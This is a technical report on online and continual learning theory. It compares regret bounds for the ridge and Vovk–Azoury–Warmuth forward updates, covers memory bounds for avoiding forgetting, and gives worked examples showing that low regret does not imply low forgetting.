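If some model is best on every task, this learner never forgets. That model remains a candidate after every round, so any other remaining candidate must do equally well on each task. Peng and colleagues also argue that the learner needs all the information it stores. If its records did not show whether a particular model solves the earlier tasks, the learner could not recognise that model if a later task left it as the only common solution.

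Computing the whole set is impractical for most models, which is why Peng and colleagues call the learner ideal. It is feasible for linear regression, where the learner stores one solution and the directions in which the weights can move without changing any prediction on past inputs. After task 1 in the two-task example, these are the solution (1, 0) and the direction (0, 1). To fit task 2, the learner adds *a* times that direction to the weights, choosing *a* so that 0.6 + 0.8*a* = 0. This gives *a* = −0.75 and the weights (1, −0.75), which are the joint solution. Plain fitting was still 0.06 away from that solution after six fits.

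Peng and Vidal show that the ridge update becomes the Ideal Continual Learner's update when past errors have infinite weight relative to the penalty. With finite weights, the ridge update does not need the tasks to share a solution, and the two methods differ when tasks conflict. On the kiosk's two conflicting 10-degree days, the Ideal Continual Learner sets the model's weight to 3 on the first day and can never change it, while retraining without a penalty gives 2.5.

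Retraining can therefore increase the loss on old data, and an update that matches it does the same. Peng and Vidal give an example with one weight and no penalty, in which task 1 has input 2 and label 4 and task 2 has input 1 and label 1. The best weight is 2 for task 1 and 1 for task 2, and the ridge update ends at 1.8, which raises the squared error on task 1 from 0 to 0.16. If task 2 appears ten times instead of once, the weight falls to 1.29 and the squared error on task 1 rises to 2.04. The error rises because the newer data outweigh the old task, even though the learner still has a perfect summary of the past.

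### How much memory retention needs

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what a learner needs to avoid forgetting. They call a learner optimal if its model meets a chosen standard on every task so far, such as having all its predictions within a set tolerance. They prove that if the range of possible tasks is wide enough, an optimal learner must have "perfect memory", meaning that it can reconstruct at least one model from every group of equally good models that the past tasks have not ruled out. It does not have to store past examples to do this. In linear regression with a shared solution, it can store just the Ideal Continual Learner's one solution and free directions.

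Knoblauch and colleagues also conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They argue that an optimal learner could decide whether two sets of acceptable models overlap, which can be very hard. One of their examples, linear models with a tolerance on each prediction, is doubtful because a learner that stores all the data can write each tolerance as a pair of linear inequalities. Standard linear programming algorithms can then find weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time. Peng and colleagues avoid the hardness result by assuming that a shared solution exists.

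Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, count the memory in bits. Their learner goes through a sequence of tasks once and can draw as many examples from each as it wants. One rule in a known class fits all the tasks, and the learner must finish with a predictor whose error rate is at most ε on each. For some classes, they prove that the memory must grow at least in proportion to

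*kdb*/ε

where *k* is the number of tasks, *b* is the number of bits in one input, and *d* measures the richness of the class. This is roughly the space needed to store enough examples to learn every task separately.

A simplified version of their construction shows where the requirement comes from. Suppose a mail filter is trained on *k* tasks in turn, each consisting of a few legitimate senders from a different company. A filter that lets everything through makes no mistakes on these tasks. A final task then consists of many spam addresses at one of the companies. The filter now has to block that company's addresses except for the few legitimate senders from the earlier task. Because the final task could involve any of the companies, the filter must have stored the legitimate senders from all of them.

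This bound rules out a method that retains everything in a small memory for every class of models. The ridge update can still use a fixed amount of memory, because the bound applies to specially constructed classes and linear regression has a summary that does not grow with the number of tasks.

Returning to old tasks sharply reduces the memory required. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that goes through the whole sequence *c* times and replaces the factor *k*/ε with (*k*/ε)^(2/*c*), apart from some smaller factors. With 1,000 tasks and an error rate of 1%, ten passes reduce that factor from 100,000 to 10. The algorithm combines several rules by a vote, so its final predictor may lie outside the original class. The number of passes it needs to get down to about the memory for one task grows as the logarithm of *k*/ε. Chen and colleagues prove that if the final predictor must be a single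 rule from the class, this number grows at least as a power of *k*/ε in the worst case.

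## Regret bounds for two incremental updates: ridge and forward

After every round, the ridge update has the same weights that full retraining would give, but it must predict each label before learning from it. For squared loss, the regret this causes grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, as long as the predictions stay within the range of the labels. The forward update adds a penalty computed from the next input before its label is known. Its regret bound is a quarter of ridge's and holds without any condition on the predictions.

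Vovk proved both bounds in *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression* (1997). Azoury and Warmuth gave shorter proofs in 2001. The forward update is now widely known as the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster.

In both bounds, the comparator's loss includes the ridge penalty. Let *U*ₜ be the penalised total loss on the first *t* examples:

*U*ₜ(*w*) = ½λ‖*w*‖² + Σ ½(*w*·*x*ₛ − *y*ₛ)²

Regret below means the learner's total loss minus the lowest value of *U*_T, and the bounds are upper limits on this difference. Adding ½λ‖*u*‖² to a bound gives a bound on ordinary regret against a fixed model *u*.

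### The ridge bound

In round *t* the learner predicts with *w*ₜ₋₁, the ridge weights for the first *t* − 1 examples. *U*ₜ is *U*ₜ₋₁ plus the loss on the new example, so the learner's loss in that round is *U*ₜ(*w*ₜ₋₁) − *U*ₜ₋₁(*w*ₜ₋₁). Subtracting and adding *U*ₜ(*w*ₜ) splits it in two:

[*U*ₜ(*w*ₜ₋₁) − *U*ₜ(*w*ₜ)] + [*U*ₜ(*w*ₜ) − *U*ₜ₋₁(*w*ₜ₋₁)]

The second bracket is the rise in the lowest possible penalised loss. Over all rounds these rises add up to the comparator's loss, so the regret is the sum of the first brackets:

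Regret = Σ [*U*ₜ(*w*ₜ₋₁) − *U*ₜ(*w*ₜ)]

Each term is a Bregman divergence, the extra loss on all the data so far, including the new example, from keeping the old weights. Since *U*ₜ is quadratic, the term equals ½(*w*ₜ₋₁ − *w*ₜ)ᵀ*A*ₜ(*w*ₜ₋₁ − *w*ₜ). The ridge update moves the weights by *A*ₜ⁻¹*x*ₜ times the prediction error *e*ₜ, and substituting this gives

*U*ₜ(*w*ₜ₋₁) − *U*ₜ(*w*ₜ) = ½*e*ₜ²*h*ₜ, where *h*ₜ = *x*ₜᵀ*A*ₜ⁻¹*x*ₜ

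Statisticians call *h*ₜ the leverage of the example. It lies between 0 and 1, and the update reduces the error on the new example from *e*ₜ to (1 − *h*ₜ)*e*ₜ. An input unlike any before it has leverage near 1 if the penalty is small, while one that resembles many earlier inputs has leverage near 0.

In the earlier one-weight example, the penalty is 1 and the learner receives an input of 1 with label 2, then an input of 2 with label 3. The errors are 2 and 1, and the leverages are 1/2 and 4/6. The regret is therefore ½ × 4 × 1/2 + ½ × 1 × 4/6, or 1.33. Subtracting the lowest penalised loss, 1.17, from the learner's total loss, 2.5, gives the same number.

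The next step is to bound the sum of the leverages. With one weight, *h*ₜ is *x*ₜ²/*A*ₜ, which equals 1 − *A*ₜ₋₁/*A*ₜ. Azoury and Warmuth prove that the same formula holds for several weights if determinants replace the matrices. Since 1 − 1/*z* is never more than ln *z*, each leverage is at most ln(det *A*ₜ / det *A*ₜ₋₁). When these logarithms are added up, everything cancels except the first and last determinants:

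Σ *h*ₜ ≤ ln(det *A*_T / det *A*₀) ≤ *d* ln(1 + *TX*²/λ)

Here *d* is the number of weights and *X* is the largest absolute value of any single input. The second inequality holds because the determinant of *A*_T is at most the product of its diagonal entries, each of which is at most λ + *TX*².

If every label and every prediction lies between −*Y* and *Y*, no error exceeds 2*Y*, and

Regret of ridge ≤ 2*Y*²*d* ln(1 + *TX*²/λ)

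### When ridge's predictions leave the range

The condition on the predictions is necessary because ridge can predict values outside the range from −*Y* to *Y* even when all the labels are within it. Suppose the penalty is 0.01, the first input is 1 with label 1, and the second input is 10 with label −1. After the first example the weight is 0.99, so ridge predicts 9.9 in the second round and its regret reaches 59. The formula with *Y* = 1 would give a limit of about 20.

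Azoury and Warmuth suggest clipping, which replaces a prediction outside the range with the nearest value inside it. The learner must know *Y* to do this. Clipping never increases the error, and the regret in a round is then at most half the squared clipped error times the leverage, so the bound holds again. In the example, the learner would predict 1 instead of 9.9.

### The forward update

Expanding the squared loss in round *t* gives three terms:

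½(*w*·*x*ₜ)² − *y*ₜ(*w*·*x*ₜ) + ½*y*ₜ²

The first term depends only on the input, which the learner has before it predicts. The forward update adds this term to the penalised loss on the past data and minimises the total, *U*ₜ₋₁(*w*) + ½(*w*·*x*ₜ)². Orabona derives the update by moving the known term from the loss into the penalty. Azoury and Warmuth describe the same term as an estimate of the next loss, based on guessing that the next label will be 0.

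Ridge predicts with the weights *A*ₜ₋₁⁻¹*b*ₜ₋₁ and forward with *A*ₜ⁻¹*b*ₜ₋₁, so the only difference is that the matrix already includes the new input. By the Sherman–Morrison formula,

forward prediction = (1 − *h*ₜ) × ridge prediction

*Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) gives the same shrinkage as a factor of 1/(1 + *q*ₜ), where *q*ₜ is *x*ₜᵀ*A*ₜ₋₁⁻¹*x*ₜ. The prediction shrinks most when the input is unfamiliar. In the earlier example where ridge's prediction was out of range, the leverage is 0.99, and ridge predicts 9.9 while forward predicts 0.1.

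When the label arrives, the learner adds *y*ₜ*x*ₜ to *b*, and the guess of 0 has no further effect. Forward stores the same summary as ridge, so it can produce the retrained weights, *A*ₜ⁻¹*b*ₜ, at any time.

### Why the forward bound is a quarter of ridge's

Azoury and Warmuth derive forward's exact regret from Bregman divergences, as they do for ridge. A shorter route starts from the ridge calculation. Let *r*ₜ be ridge's prediction. Ridge's loss in round *t* is ½(*y*ₜ − *r*ₜ)², of which a fraction *h*ₜ is regret, so the rest, ½(1 − *h*ₜ)(*y*ₜ − *r*ₜ)², is the rise in the comparator's loss. Forward predicts (1 − *h*ₜ)*r*ₜ. Subtracting the same rise from its loss leaves

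½*h*ₜ[*y*ₜ² − (1 − *h*ₜ)*r*ₜ²]

For ridge the corresponding amount is ½*h*ₜ(*y*ₜ − *r*ₜ)². The label has replaced the error, and the remaining term can only lower the regret. Forward's regret in a round is therefore at most ½*Y*²*h*ₜ, and the bound on the sum of the leverages gives

Regret of forward ≤ ½*Y*²*d* ln(1 + *TX*²/λ)

The labels must still lie between −*Y* and *Y*, but the predictions don't have to. The update does not use *T*, *X* or *Y*, so they don't need to be known in advance. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) describes this combination of generality and a logarithmic guarantee as rare in online learning.

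Vovk reached the forward update by a different method, the Aggregating Algorithm. It treats every setting of the weights as a separate forecaster whose influence falls exponentially with its past loss. It then chooses a prediction whose loss stays within a set limit whatever the label is. For linear regression with a bell-shaped initial distribution of influence, this prediction is the same as the one the forward update makes.

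### Better in the worst case, not on every stream

In the earlier one-weight example, ridge predicts 2 in the second round and forward predicts 0.67. The label is 3, so ridge is closer. The next table adds the case where the second label is −3.

| | Ridge | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in round 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Total loss if the label is 3 | 2.50 | 4.72 |
| Total loss if the label is −3 | 14.50 | 8.72 |
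| Regret if the label is 3 | 1.33 | 3.56 |
| Regret if the label is −3 | 9.33 | 3.56 |

Forward's regret in a round depends on the square of the current label but not its sign, so it is the same for both labels. Ridge gains when the new label agrees with past ones and loses heavily when it disagrees. A regret bound must hold for every stream, including those where labels disagree with the past, so forward has the better bound even though it predicts worse than ridge when the trend continues.

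Azoury and Warmuth note that either update can have the larger total loss, but they believe that forward is better in some sense that theory has not yet made precise. They compare forward to the Stein estimator, which shrinks several estimated averages to lower their expected total error.

Vovk shows that forward has the best possible constant in the bound and that ridge's constant can be four times worse on an unfavourable sequence of inputs. The factor of four is therefore not just a weakness in the proof for ridge. For the guessing game, where the only input is always 1, Azoury and Warmuth prove nearly equal bounds for the two updates. With numbers between −1 and 1, a penalty of 1 and 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 5.8 for ridge and 4.8 for forward, while the general ridge formula gives 18.4.

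The two updates' predictions also converge if later inputs resemble earlier ones, because the later inputs' leverages approach 0. When ridge's predictions are correct on average, forward's shrinking of them adds an expected ½*h*ₜ²*r*ₜ² to the loss, which soon becomes negligible.

### How large the bounds are

With 10 weights, 10,000 rounds and *X* = *Y* = λ = 1, the ridge bound is about 184, or 0.018 per round, and the forward bound is about 46, or 0.005 per round. After a million rounds, both total bounds are only 50% higher.

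Both bounds are proportional to the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, the forward bound for 10,000 rounds is 4,605. That bound is hardly useful, because a learner that always predicts 0 has regret of at most 5,000.

The determinant version is often much smaller because directions in which the inputs never vary add nothing to it. For example, if all 1,000 inputs always equal one another, they vary in only one direction and the forward bound is about 8.

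A heavier penalty also helps when there are many weights. If each input vector has *d* = 1,000 entries and Euclidean length at most 1, the determinant version gives at most ½*Y*²*d* ln(1 + *T*/(*d*λ)), which is 1,199 for λ = 1 and 48 for λ = 100. To bound ordinary regret, we add the comparator's penalty, which for a comparator of length 1 is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 50 when λ = 100. The heavier penalty reduces the total bound from about 1,200 to 98.

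Reducing the penalty to zero makes the bounds infinite. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) points out this limitation and the bounds' dependence on the largest input. It proves that, under a smoothness assumption, forward without a penalty satisfies a regret bound with high probability.

### Data in batches

Wang and colleagues extend the two bounds to streams that deliver a batch of *n* examples each round, and apply them to the output weights of their network of fixed random layers. With *T* now counting batches, their bounds are

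Ridge: 2*nY*²*d* ln(1 + *nTX*²/λ)

Forward: ½*nY*²*d* ln(1 + *nTX*²/λ)

Batching the same data multiplies the regret bound by the batch size *n*. If the 10,000 examples in the ten-weight case arrive in 200 batches of 50, the forward bound rises from 46 to about 2,300. The learner has to predict all 50 labels in a batch before it receives any of them, so it can make the same mistake 50 times.

The published proofs mistakenly use a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of *A*ₜ⁻¹ where they need an upper bound. If one input is always 0, this eigenvalue stays at 1/λ for the whole stream, and the sum in the proofs grows in proportion to *T* rather than ln *T*.

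Both logarithmic bounds still hold for batches, because Azoury and Warmuth's determinant argument also works there. For a batch of *n* examples, the leverage becomes an *n* × *n* matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at most ln(det *A*ₜ / det *A*ₜ₋₁). The ridge bound uses the batch's squared errors, which add up to at most 4*nY*². The forward bound uses squared labels instead, which add up to at most *nY*².

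### A sharper bound that fails

Wang and colleagues also state a stronger version of the forward bound, which subtracts a second logarithm:

½*nY*²*d* [ln(1 + *nTX*²/λ) − ln(1 + *n*(*T* − 1)*X*²/(λ + 2*nX*²))]

As *T* grows, the difference between the two logarithms tends to a constant. For one weight, one example per round and *X* = *Y* = λ = 1, the whole expression approaches 0.55. Regret would then stay below a fixed limit however long the stream ran, which contradicts the log *T* lower bound for online linear regression.

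The proof mishandles the negative term in forward's exact regret. An upper bound on the regret requires subtracting a lower bound on that term's magnitude, but the proof subtracts an upper bound.

A three-round example shows that the sharper formula can fail. Let every input be 1, the labels 1, −1 and 1, and the penalty 1. Forward predicts 0, 1/3 and 0, for a total loss of 1.889. The lowest penalised loss is 1.375, so the regret is 0.514, which exceeds the sharper formula's bound of 0.438 but is within the ordinary logarithmic bound of 0.693.

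Wang and colleagues also use the sharper formula to compare how fast the two bounds grow. When both bounds are written in logarithmic form, forward's grows exactly a quarter as fast as ridge's.

The paper calls its measure "dynamic regret", but the formula compares the learner with a single fixed model, so it is static regret. Dynamic regret uses a comparator that can change during the stream.

*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* shows how far apart static and dynamic regret can be, using a stream whose labels are −1 for the first half and 1 for the second. With an input that is always 1, a penalty of 1 and 10,000 rounds, forward has a total loss of about 5,000. The best fixed weight has about the same loss, so the static regret is close to zero. A comparator that switches weights halfway has zero loss, so the dynamic regret is about 5,000. The logarithmic bounds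 therefore do not show that either update keeps up with changing data.

### Tests on real data

Wang and colleagues compared the two updates on 15 regression data sets (60 to 7,628 examples each), 25 classification data sets (150 to 20,000 each), and six larger classification data sets, the largest with about a million examples. The comparison included six other online networks, one of which retrains on stored data. The next table gives regression error as root-mean-square error on normalised data, where lower is better.

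| Test | Ridge | Forward | Retraining network | Data sets where forward beat ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, mean test error | 0.0503 | 0.0464 | 0.0985 | 11 of 15 |
| Classification, mean accuracy | 83.6% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 19 of 25 |
| Large classification, mean accuracy | 92.7% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 5 of 6 |

For the difference between ridge and forward, the paper gives p-values of 0.038 in regression and 0.009 in classification. It describes the test as paired but names a software function for unpaired data. A standard paired test on the published regression errors gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the regression difference is still significant. But the typical improvement is small. Three data sets account for about 70% of the difference in mean regression error, and on several others the two updates are almost equal.

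Ridge already matches retraining on the same fixed features, so the comparison with the retraining network is between different kinds of network. That network's weaker average is therefore not evidence against retraining. On the largest data set, of poker hands, the retraining network was the most accurate, with 96.6% against 93.5% for forward, but it took 14 minutes while forward took five.

Wang and colleagues also ran ridge and forward with identical settings on three data sets and measured test performance as the batches arrived.

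| Data set | Stage | Ridge | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, test error | after 10 batches | 0.0527 | 0.0304 |
| Weather, test error | after 22 batches (end) | 0.0228 | 0.0213 |
| Letters, accuracy | after 16 batches | 73.3% | 91.2% |
| Letters, accuracy | after 34 batches (end) | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| Poker hands, accuracy | after 371 batches (end) | 90.28% | 90.30% |

Forward's advantage over ridge is largest early in the stream and then shrinks, as expected from the fading leverages. On the poker hands data set, it has almost disappeared by the end. Forward led ridge by three percentage points on that data set in the main comparison, so much of that lead probably comes from differences in tuning rather than the update.

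These experiments don't test the theorems directly, because the tables report performance on held-out data and the theorems bound the total loss on the stream. For classification, the theorems bound squared error rather than the number of mistakes. Simulations in the same paper did measure regret, which was lower for forward. The simulations used independent inputs from a fixed distribution, but the theorems also cover harder settings.

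The evidence is also limited to tabular data with at most 64 input features per example, and to networks whose hidden layers never change. Wang and colleagues run the forward update at the end of each round, when the next batch of inputs is already available. They justify this by noting that labelling is slow, so inputs often arrive well before their labels. If the inputs arrive only when the prediction is due, forward can still use them, but the program must update its matrix before it can predict.

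Each of these streams also has a single task with a fixed set of classes. *Randomized Neural Network with Adaptive Forward Regularization* (2025) applies the forward approach to class-incremental learning.

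## Why low regret does not guarantee low forgetting

The logarithmic regret bounds for ridge and forward limit a learner's losses on data it has not yet trained on. Forgetting is measured by testing the latest model on old data, which these bounds do not cover. A learner with very low regret can therefore forget half of what it learned, and high regret is possible without any forgetting.

### Two measures from one table of losses

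Both measures come from a table of every model's loss on every task. The next table gives the squared errors for the earlier two-task example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and labels 1 and 0.

| | Starting weights | After fitting task 1 | After fitting task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Task 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Regret uses each task's loss just before the learner trains on it, which is 1 for task 1 and 0.36 for task 2. The joint solution has zero loss, so the regret is 1.36. Forgetting uses each task's loss in the last column minus its loss just after the learner trained on it. The difference is 0.13 for task 1 and 0 for task 2, or 0.065 on average. The two calculations share no entries, so a bound on one does not limit the other unless a further assumption connects them.

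Papers on continual learning often leave out the comparator. Evron and colleagues contrast the two measures in their 2022 paper, and define average regret as

(1/*k*) Σ ‖*X*ₜ*w*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ‖²

This is the average loss on the next task, without subtracting the loss of the best fixed model. In their setting the omission makes no difference, because the tasks are jointly realisable and the best fixed model has zero loss. With noisy labels it does matter, because the average next-task loss stays high even for a learner whose regret per round tends to zero.

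### Negative regret and a forgotten first half

Suppose the input is always 1, and the label is 1 for 1,000 rounds and then −1 for 1,000 rounds. The loss is (prediction − label)². One learner starts with a weight of 0 and after each round sets it to the label it just saw. Its loss is 1 in the first round, 4 in round 1,001 and 0 in every other round. The best fixed weight is 0, which has a loss of 1 in every round, so the learner's regret is 5 − 2,000 = −1,995. Its final weight is −1, which is wrong on every example in the first half.

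Unlike repeating the last label, online gradient descent has a regret guarantee, but it forgets just as much on this stream. If its weight must stay between −1 and 1, Zinkevich's bound limits its regret over 2,000 such rounds to 358. With the learning rate from that bound, its actual regret is −1,887 and its final weight is almost exactly −1.

The running mean of the labels is the model full retraining would give. The next table compares the three learners, which all start at 0. Each half of the stream counts as one task.

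| | Repeat last label | Gradient descent | Running mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss over the stream | 5 | 113 | 2,002.5 |
| Regret | −1,995 | −1,887 | 2.5 |
| Final weight | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Final loss per example, first half | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Final loss per example, second half | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgetting | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The running mean has the highest regret and the least forgetting. It still forgets something, because the two halves conflict. Its final loss of 1 per example is the lowest that any single weight can reach on the whole stream. (Whether the first half is still worth remembering is a separate question.)

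The same thing happens with real images. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tests a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few examples. Online accuracy, like regret, scores each prediction on the next example in the stream. On CGLM, a data set with 10,788 classes, repeating the most recent label gave an average online accuracy of 50%, because neighbouring examples often share a label. When the test examples came from further ahead in the stream, the blind classifier's accuracy fell to nearly that of random guessing. It would also misclassify almost all past examples, because at any given time it assigns the same label to every image.

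### The same gap without conflicting labels

Low regret can accompany heavy forgetting even when one model fits every task perfectly. In the earlier sequence of 100 tasks, the input turns by 9 degrees at each of the last ten tasks. The squared errors on each task just before the model fits it add up to 0.22, or about 0.002 per task. The joint solution has zero loss, so the regret is also 0.22, while forgetting at the end of the sequence is 0.74.

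Longer sequences of this kind widen the gap. Evron and colleagues note that as the number of tasks grows, the average next-task loss tends to zero while forgetting tends to 1, its maximum. By the earlier argument from Pythagoras's theorem, the total next-task squared error cannot exceed ‖*w*\*‖², which is 1 in these sequences. The regret therefore never exceeds 1, which is an even stronger bound than the logarithmic ones.

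### No forgetting and high regret

Evron and colleagues also point to the opposite case, a sequence of tasks whose inputs are at right angles to one another. Suppose the kiosk introduces a new ice-cream flavour every day and sells 100 cones of it. The model has one weight per flavour, and the input is 1 for the day's flavour and 0 for all the others. The label is the number of cones sold, in hundreds, so it is always 1.

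All the weights start at 0, so every morning the model forecasts that no one will buy the new flavour, and its squared error is 1. That evening the update sets the flavour's weight to 1, and no later update changes it, so the model forgets nothing. But a model with every weight equal to 1 would have had no loss, so the regret after *T* days is *T*. Storing all the records would not help, because ridge regression on the whole past also gives each new flavour a weight of 0.

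This example requires as many weights as rounds, because a model with *d* weights can have at most *d* inputs at right angles to one another. It is consistent with the logarithmic bounds, which are proportional to the number of weights and so allow regret of order *T* here. It is also consistent with the limit of ‖*w*\*‖² on the total next-task error, because the joint solution has *T* weights equal to 1, so its squared length is *T*.

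A model that never changes is a simpler example, because its loss on old tasks cannot rise and its forgetting is therefore zero however badly it predicts. Levinstein and colleagues raise a related problem: forgetting measured as an increase in loss can be negative if the learner does not fit each task completely. Suppose a learner moves its weight halfway to the label in each round and sees the label 1 twice. Its weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and its squared error on the first example falls from 0.25 to 0.06. Levinstein and colleagues therefore prefer the "seen-task loss", which is the current model's average loss on the tasks so far, without subtracting any earlier loss. On the stream of new flavours, a model whose weights stay at 0 has a seen-task loss of 1, compared with 0 for the model that learns each flavour.

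Some methods treat current-task performance and low forgetting as a trade-off. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) uses a method from control theory in which a single parameter, *V*, sets the balance. The guarantee on current-task performance has an error of order 1/*V*, and the bound on forgetting is of order *V*, so increasing *V* tightens the performance guarantee but loosens the bound on forgetting.

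### How random order connects them

When the 2,000 labels from the first example are shuffled, a learner that repeats the last label is wrong about half the time, and its regret rises from −1,995 to about 2,000. Gradient descent with the same learning rate keeps its prediction close to 0. Its regret is a little over 20, and its final model has an average squared error of about 1.01 on the whole data set, compared with 2 in the original order. As with random task order earlier, this is because the next example is a fair sample of all the data.

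In their 2025 paper, Evron and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality for jointly realisable tasks. If the learner starts at zero and fits each task completely, its expected forgetting after *k* tasks in random order is at most

E‖*X*ₖ*w*ₖ₋₁ − *y*ₖ‖² + *R*²‖*w*\*‖²/*k*

where *R* bounds the size of the inputs and forgetting includes the factor of one half. The first term is the expected squared error on the latest task just before the learner fits it, which is a next-task loss. If the tasks are independent draws, it is also the expected squared error of *w*ₖ₋₁ averaged over the whole collection of tasks.

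The proof compares the final model with the one the learner would have reached by skipping some old task *t*. The second model never trained on *t*, so when tasks come in random order, its expected error on *t* is the same as on a new task, which gives the first term. The two models differ only because of the step at task *t*, and later projections cannot increase the difference. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of all *k* steps add up to at most ‖*w*\*‖², and averaging over the tasks gives the second term.

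A regret bound also limits the sum of the losses of all the models, but the inequality depends on the loss of the last one. Evron and colleagues prove that, after *k* tasks in random order, the last model's expected next-task loss is at most about (e*k*)^(3/4) times the average over all the models. After 10,000 tasks, this factor is about 2,100. This is why their forgetting bound falls only as 1/*k*^(1/4), although the average next-task loss falls as 1/*k*.

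Dereziński and Dong's 1/*k* rate later closed this gap for linear regression, up to a constant factor. Schliserman and Koren closed it up to logarithmic factors for other smooth convex losses that share a minimum. Their proof compares the last model with the models 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps before it, while older proofs compared it with far more earlier models.

A learner can also avoid the problem by keeping the average of its past weights instead of the last ones. Evron and colleagues sketched a proof in 2022 that the averaged model's forgetting is of order 1/*k* when tasks arrive randomly.

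The choice of measure also matters less when tasks come in random order. Levinstein and colleagues note that forgetting, seen-task loss and the average loss over all tasks are then typically close, and Attia and colleagues prove bounds for both forgetting and the average loss. When jointly realisable tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, next-task loss and forgetting also both tend to zero, though possibly at different rates.

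### Bounds on both measures in any order

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data*, bound both measures without assuming random order or independent examples. Their learner stores a matrix of past inputs, as the ridge update does, and uses it to scale each step. It also keeps its weights within a known distance of zero. In their main result, one set of weights *w*\* generates the labels of all tasks, possibly with noise. If *L*\* is the average loss of *w*\* on the first *t* tasks, then with probability 1

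average loss of the latest model on the tasks so far = *L*\* + O(√(log *t* / *t*))

average next-task loss = *L*\* + O(log *t* / *t*)

The notation O(…) means "at most a constant times". Zhu and colleagues call these quantities forgetting and regret. In this report's terms, their forgetting is seen-task loss, and their regret minus *L*\* is regret per task against *w*\*. Ignoring constants, the error term after 10,000 tasks is 0.03 for old tasks and 0.0009 for new tasks, so the guarantee for old tasks is much weaker.

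The theorem requires bounded inputs and a finite number of examples per task. The noise must average to zero given the past, so that the slope of the loss at *w*\* also averages to zero. The loss must be curved enough, but not too curved, over any bounded range of predictions. Linear regression, logistic regression and regression with labels cut off at fixed limits all qualify. The inputs do not need to vary in every direction. If they don't, the weights may fail to converge to *w*\*, but errors in directions absent from the inputs do not affect the loss.

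Zhu and colleagues also cover linear regression in which the best weights differ from task to task. They assume that these weights vary around a common centre, with each deviation averaging to zero given the past. With bounded inputs the rates are the same as before, but *L*\* is now the loss at the centre, which includes the loss caused by differences between tasks. In a simulation with 100 tasks and two weights, plain gradient descent kept jumping between groups of similar tasks, while their learner settled near the centre. The stream of 1s followed by −1s does not meet the zero-average condition, because after a few rounds the past labels predict which way the next one will differ from the centre.

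*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) bounds forgetting for gradient descent that stores no matrix and goes over each task's examples once. The bounds include the squared distances between the best weights for different tasks. For strongly convex losses without noise, and with plenty of data per task, the bound approaches twice the average squared distance between the last task's best weights and those of the earlier tasks. On the stream of 1s and −1s, this limit is 2 × 2² = 8.

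Cao and colleagues define forgetting as the increase in squared distance from an old task's best weights, averaged over the earlier tasks. For a learner that repeats the last label, this increase is 4, half the bound. The distance terms disappear if all tasks share the same best weights, but a learner can still forget in the usual sense, with error rising on earlier tasks. In the 100-task sequence, the squared error on each of the first 90 tasks rises from 0 to 0.78, yet forgetting is negative by Cao and colleagues' definition because the squared distance to the joint solution falls from 1 to 0.78.

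### The extra premise

An argument from low regret to low forgetting therefore needs another premise. For the ridge update, that premise is equality with the retrained model, and it gives a guarantee on old data without using regret at all. The ridge weights *w*ₜ minimise the penalised loss *U*ₜ on all the data so far, so for any fixed weights *u*,

total past loss of *w*ₜ ≤ *U*ₜ(*w*ₜ) ≤ *U*ₜ(*u*) = total past loss of *u* + ½λ‖*u*‖²

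Dividing by *t* shows that the current model's average loss on past examples exceeds that of any fixed model *u* by at most λ‖*u*‖²/(2*t*). With λ = 1, ‖*u*‖ = 1 and 10,000 examples, this is at most 0.00005. The bound holds for examples in any order, even if no single model fits them all.

For linear regression, the update in Zhu and colleagues' main theorem can be set to match ridge regression, as long as the weights stay within the allowed distance of zero. In that case, this short argument gives a better rate on old data than their theorem does. The theorem is more useful for models such as logistic regression, where an update with a small fixed memory generally can't match retraining exactly.

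Wang and colleagues prove both a regret bound and equality with retraining for their network of fixed random layers. Only the equality supports their claim that the network does not forget. With online gradient descent in place of the ridge update, the network could still have a regret bound of order √*T*, but it could forget the first half of a stream, as in the example with 1s and −1s. The forward update does provide the equality that the claim needs, because it stores the same summary as ridge.

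An incremental learner that produces the same model as retraining on all past data protects performance on old data only as well as retraining does. If a learner has only a regret bound and its data does not arrive in random order, we have to keep some old examples and test its latest model on them to find out how much it has forgotten.

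## What to compare with when the data keep changing

On a drifting stream, the model retrained on all past data and the best fixed model in hindsight can both forecast badly. Suppose a sensor's reading climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 100,000 rounds, the input is always 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The best fixed weight is 0.5, with a total loss of 4,167. The retrained model predicts the average of the past readings, which is always about half the current one. Its total loss is also 4,167, so its static regret is close to zero, but in the last round it predicts 0.5 when the reading is 1.

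Online gradient descent with Zinkevich's learning rate stays within 0.004 of the readings and has a total loss of about 0.5. Its static regret is roughly −4,166, so it beat every fixed model, but static regret doesn't measure how well it tracked the sensor. Measuring that requires a comparator that can also change.

### A comparator that moves

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of models *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*_T instead of a single one:

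Dynamic regret = Σ ℓₜ(*w*ₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(*u*ₜ)

In the sensor example, the sequence that always equals the current reading has zero loss. The retrained model has a dynamic regret of 4,167 against this sequence, and gradient descent has a dynamic regret of about 0.5.

No learner can keep up with a comparator that predicts every coin flip, so bounds on dynamic regret depend on how far the comparator moves in total, its path length *P*:

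*P* = Σ ‖*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁‖

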